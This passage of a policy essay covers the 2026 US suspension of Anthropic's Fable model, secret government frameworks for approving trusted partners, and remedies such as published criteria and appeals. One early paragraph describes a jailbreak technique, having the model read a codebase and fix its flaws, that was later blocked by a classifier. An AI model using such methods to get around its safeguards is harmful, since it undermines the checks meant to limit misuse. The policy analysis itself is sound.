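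Officials disagreed that control would make the United States lose its lead. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, said the two weeks of talks with Anthropic had served both American leadership in AI and national security. A State Department representative told Combs that technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive".

### Was Fable dangerous enough?

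The evidence Anthropic received was weaker than the general argument. The company said officials described one possible jailbreak but gave it no written details. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, previously known flaws.

Anthropic then tried the same demonstration on other models and reported that at least eight could do it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had reasons to play down the danger, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed Amazon's analysis of the research on Fable and also found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in his industry saw a factual basis for the directive. At least 100 AI executives, security experts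 and academics wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director to express concern.

The government may have had evidence that it could not share, in which case outsiders cannot judge whether it was right. On the public evidence, though, the suspension delayed attackers very little, because they could get the same help from other models. Defenders lost access to both Fable and Mythos.

Nationality was also a poor test of danger. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, whom the directive did not cover. The directive did cover honest defenders abroad, even though Anthropic had just extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries.

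The pressure led to one change in the safeguards. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that would block the reported technique. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) presents stronger safeguards and wider cooperation as the conditions for restoring access. But Anthropic considers the blocked behaviour routine defensive work, so the classifier may inconvenience defenders more than anyone else.

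John Coleman, legislative counsel at the free-speech group FIRE, objected on different grounds, calling the government's control over access a "power grab" without democratic accountability. People use these models to write, argue and learn, so a list of approved customers for a general model such as Sol determines who can use a new tool for expression. His objection has less force against limits on a specialised model that writes exploits.

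### A list that outsiders cannot read

Reports in July suggested that the government's role had become permanent. CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on the 17th that the administration was now dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. As relayed in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval. Quartz (2026) also relayed CNBC's claim that a new programme called Gold Eagle would be the central body deciding which partners got access.

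But a White House official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse that receives reports of software flaws and coordinates patches. The June order had made that clearinghouse and the choice of trusted partners separate tasks. If CNBC's sources were right, the administration had combined them.

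According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, officials finished the framework for voluntary reviews by the 1 August deadline and briefed leading AI companies on 4 August. They did not plan to publish it. Fortune reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign governments would qualify.

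The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership of the trusted-partner programme might be one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America". Without published criteria, a company that wants to join can't tell whether better security or lobbying would help, or whether it has any chance of getting in.

Secrecy also favours the companies that have already seen the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that become a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI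 Strategy* (2026).

The framework was still confidential on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration's next large step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that six companies signed on 29 September. None of the accord's four layers determines who may use a model. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists them as internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board.

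On 3 December, officials and the signatories set dates for carrying out the Accord. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones concern trusted partners. A federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February.

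OpenAI and Anthropic still handle most applications themselves. Anthropic's joint review with the government for its Specialized Access tier comes closest to what the June order proposed.

### The Glasswing Standard

The argument about favouritism would continue even if the choice went back to companies. *The Glasswing Standard*, a proposal posted on an online forum in 2026, would have AI companies and the government agree on a standard group of organisations that get each new model two or three months before the public. Each organisation would regularly publish its opinion on whether the model was safe to release.

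At first the group would only advise, and its members would have no authority or liability. Their reports would form a public record, so that people could learn whose judgement to trust. Later, a developer might need approval from a large majority of the group before releasing a model. Under the proposal, the information in the reports would matter as much as the patches. For example, if defenders needed twice as long to secure their systems against a new model as against the previous one, regulators would have a reason to tighten the rules.

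One critic in the discussion replied that the group would give more power to people who already have it. Established organisations would judge who is trustworthy and would mostly vouch for one another. Governments and their contractors would pass the checks easily, although some of them break into computers professionally, and the people they target might not pass. Organisations also cannot fully control their own staff. The critic expected determined attackers to work harder than defenders to get through the checks, because defenders have other jobs to do.

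The author answered that companies can monitor a few dozen organisations using a hosted model far more easily than the whole public, and could rotate which organisations get access. The critic doubted that rotation would help if every candidate had to meet the same idea of trustworthiness, and pointed out that a few months is a long time in AI. If a company launches a major model every six months, a three-month head start covers half the period in which each model is the newest.

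They came closest to agreement on what happens after early access ends. The critic conceded that early access would concentrate power somewhat less if the public eventually got the same model with the same abilities. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos does not work that way. The worry about concentrated power applies more strongly to tiers than to early access, because a difference between tiers, unlike a head start, can last as long as the provider keeps it.

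### Five remedies

Better rules could make a difference to a five-person company in Ghana that makes software for 300 clinics. It has good reason to want a model that finds software flaws, but it has no lobbyist, famous customers or American staff.

| Remedy | What the company would gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | It could tell whether to apply and what to improve | Dishonest applicants can prepare too |
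| Appeals | Reasons for a refusal, and a second decision | A slow appeal can outlast the head start |
| Independent certification | One check that several providers accept | One mistaken refusal counts everywhere |
| Reserved places | A chance against much larger applicants | It may lack the staff to use the access |
| Expiry dates | A ban or refusal ends unless somebody renews it | A limit may end before defenders have finished |

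Publishing criteria would be the easiest step. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* says officials should hide details that would help an attacker, but have no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one. It warns that secrecy invites suspicion of cronyism whether the government approves a model or blocks it. In 2024, Kembery and colleagues asked AI companies to publish their criteria for extending, withdrawing and refusing access.

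An appeal is useful only if it is quick. If a head start lasts 12 weeks and an appeal takes eight, a successful applicant gets four weeks of early access. The reviewer would also need to see the real reasons for a refusal, even secret ones, so the reviewer might have to be a judge or examiner with a security clearance. Anthropic has said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by law and based on technical facts. The same standard would suit decisions about individual users, including those made by the companies.

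Independent certification involves a trade-off that the earlier example of 10,000 applicants can show. Its checks stopped 90% of the 50 attackers and wrongly rejected 4% of the 9,950 honest applicants. Suppose everyone applies to three providers, whose checks are equally good and make mistakes independently:

| | One certifier decides for all three providers | Each provider decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
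| Attackers who get in somewhere | 5 | About 14 |
| Honest applicants rejected everywhere | 398 | Fewer than 1 |

A single certifier keeps out more attackers than separate providers would, but honest applicants it wrongly rejects have nowhere else to apply. Providers look at similar evidence and would often make the same mistakes, so the difference would be smaller than if they erred independently. A certifier would still need a good appeals process more than any single provider does. Providers could also keep the right to admit a few applicants without a certificate, if they monitored those applicants closely.

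Reserving places for small organisations would directly address the criticism that early access goes to the powerful. The June order's list of rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities is a start, but every example on it is American. A provider could set aside a tenth of its places and fill them by lottery from the small organisations that pass its security checks. The company in Ghana might also need free usage and help with patching to benefit much from a place. For foreign users, checks on an organisation's security and purpose would be more relevant than checks on nationality.

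If access decisions had an expiry date, whoever wanted to extend one would have to justify it. Had the directive of 12 June lapsed after 14 days, the Commerce Department would have had to justify keeping Fable offline after 26 June, instead of leaving Anthropic to negotiate its return. Kembery and colleagues say governments should consider how to help people who lose access, and an expiry date would at least let those people plan. Places on a partner list could expire too, and members would then have to show what they had fixed before renewing. A member that had patched nothing would lose its place, which could go to the company in Ghana.
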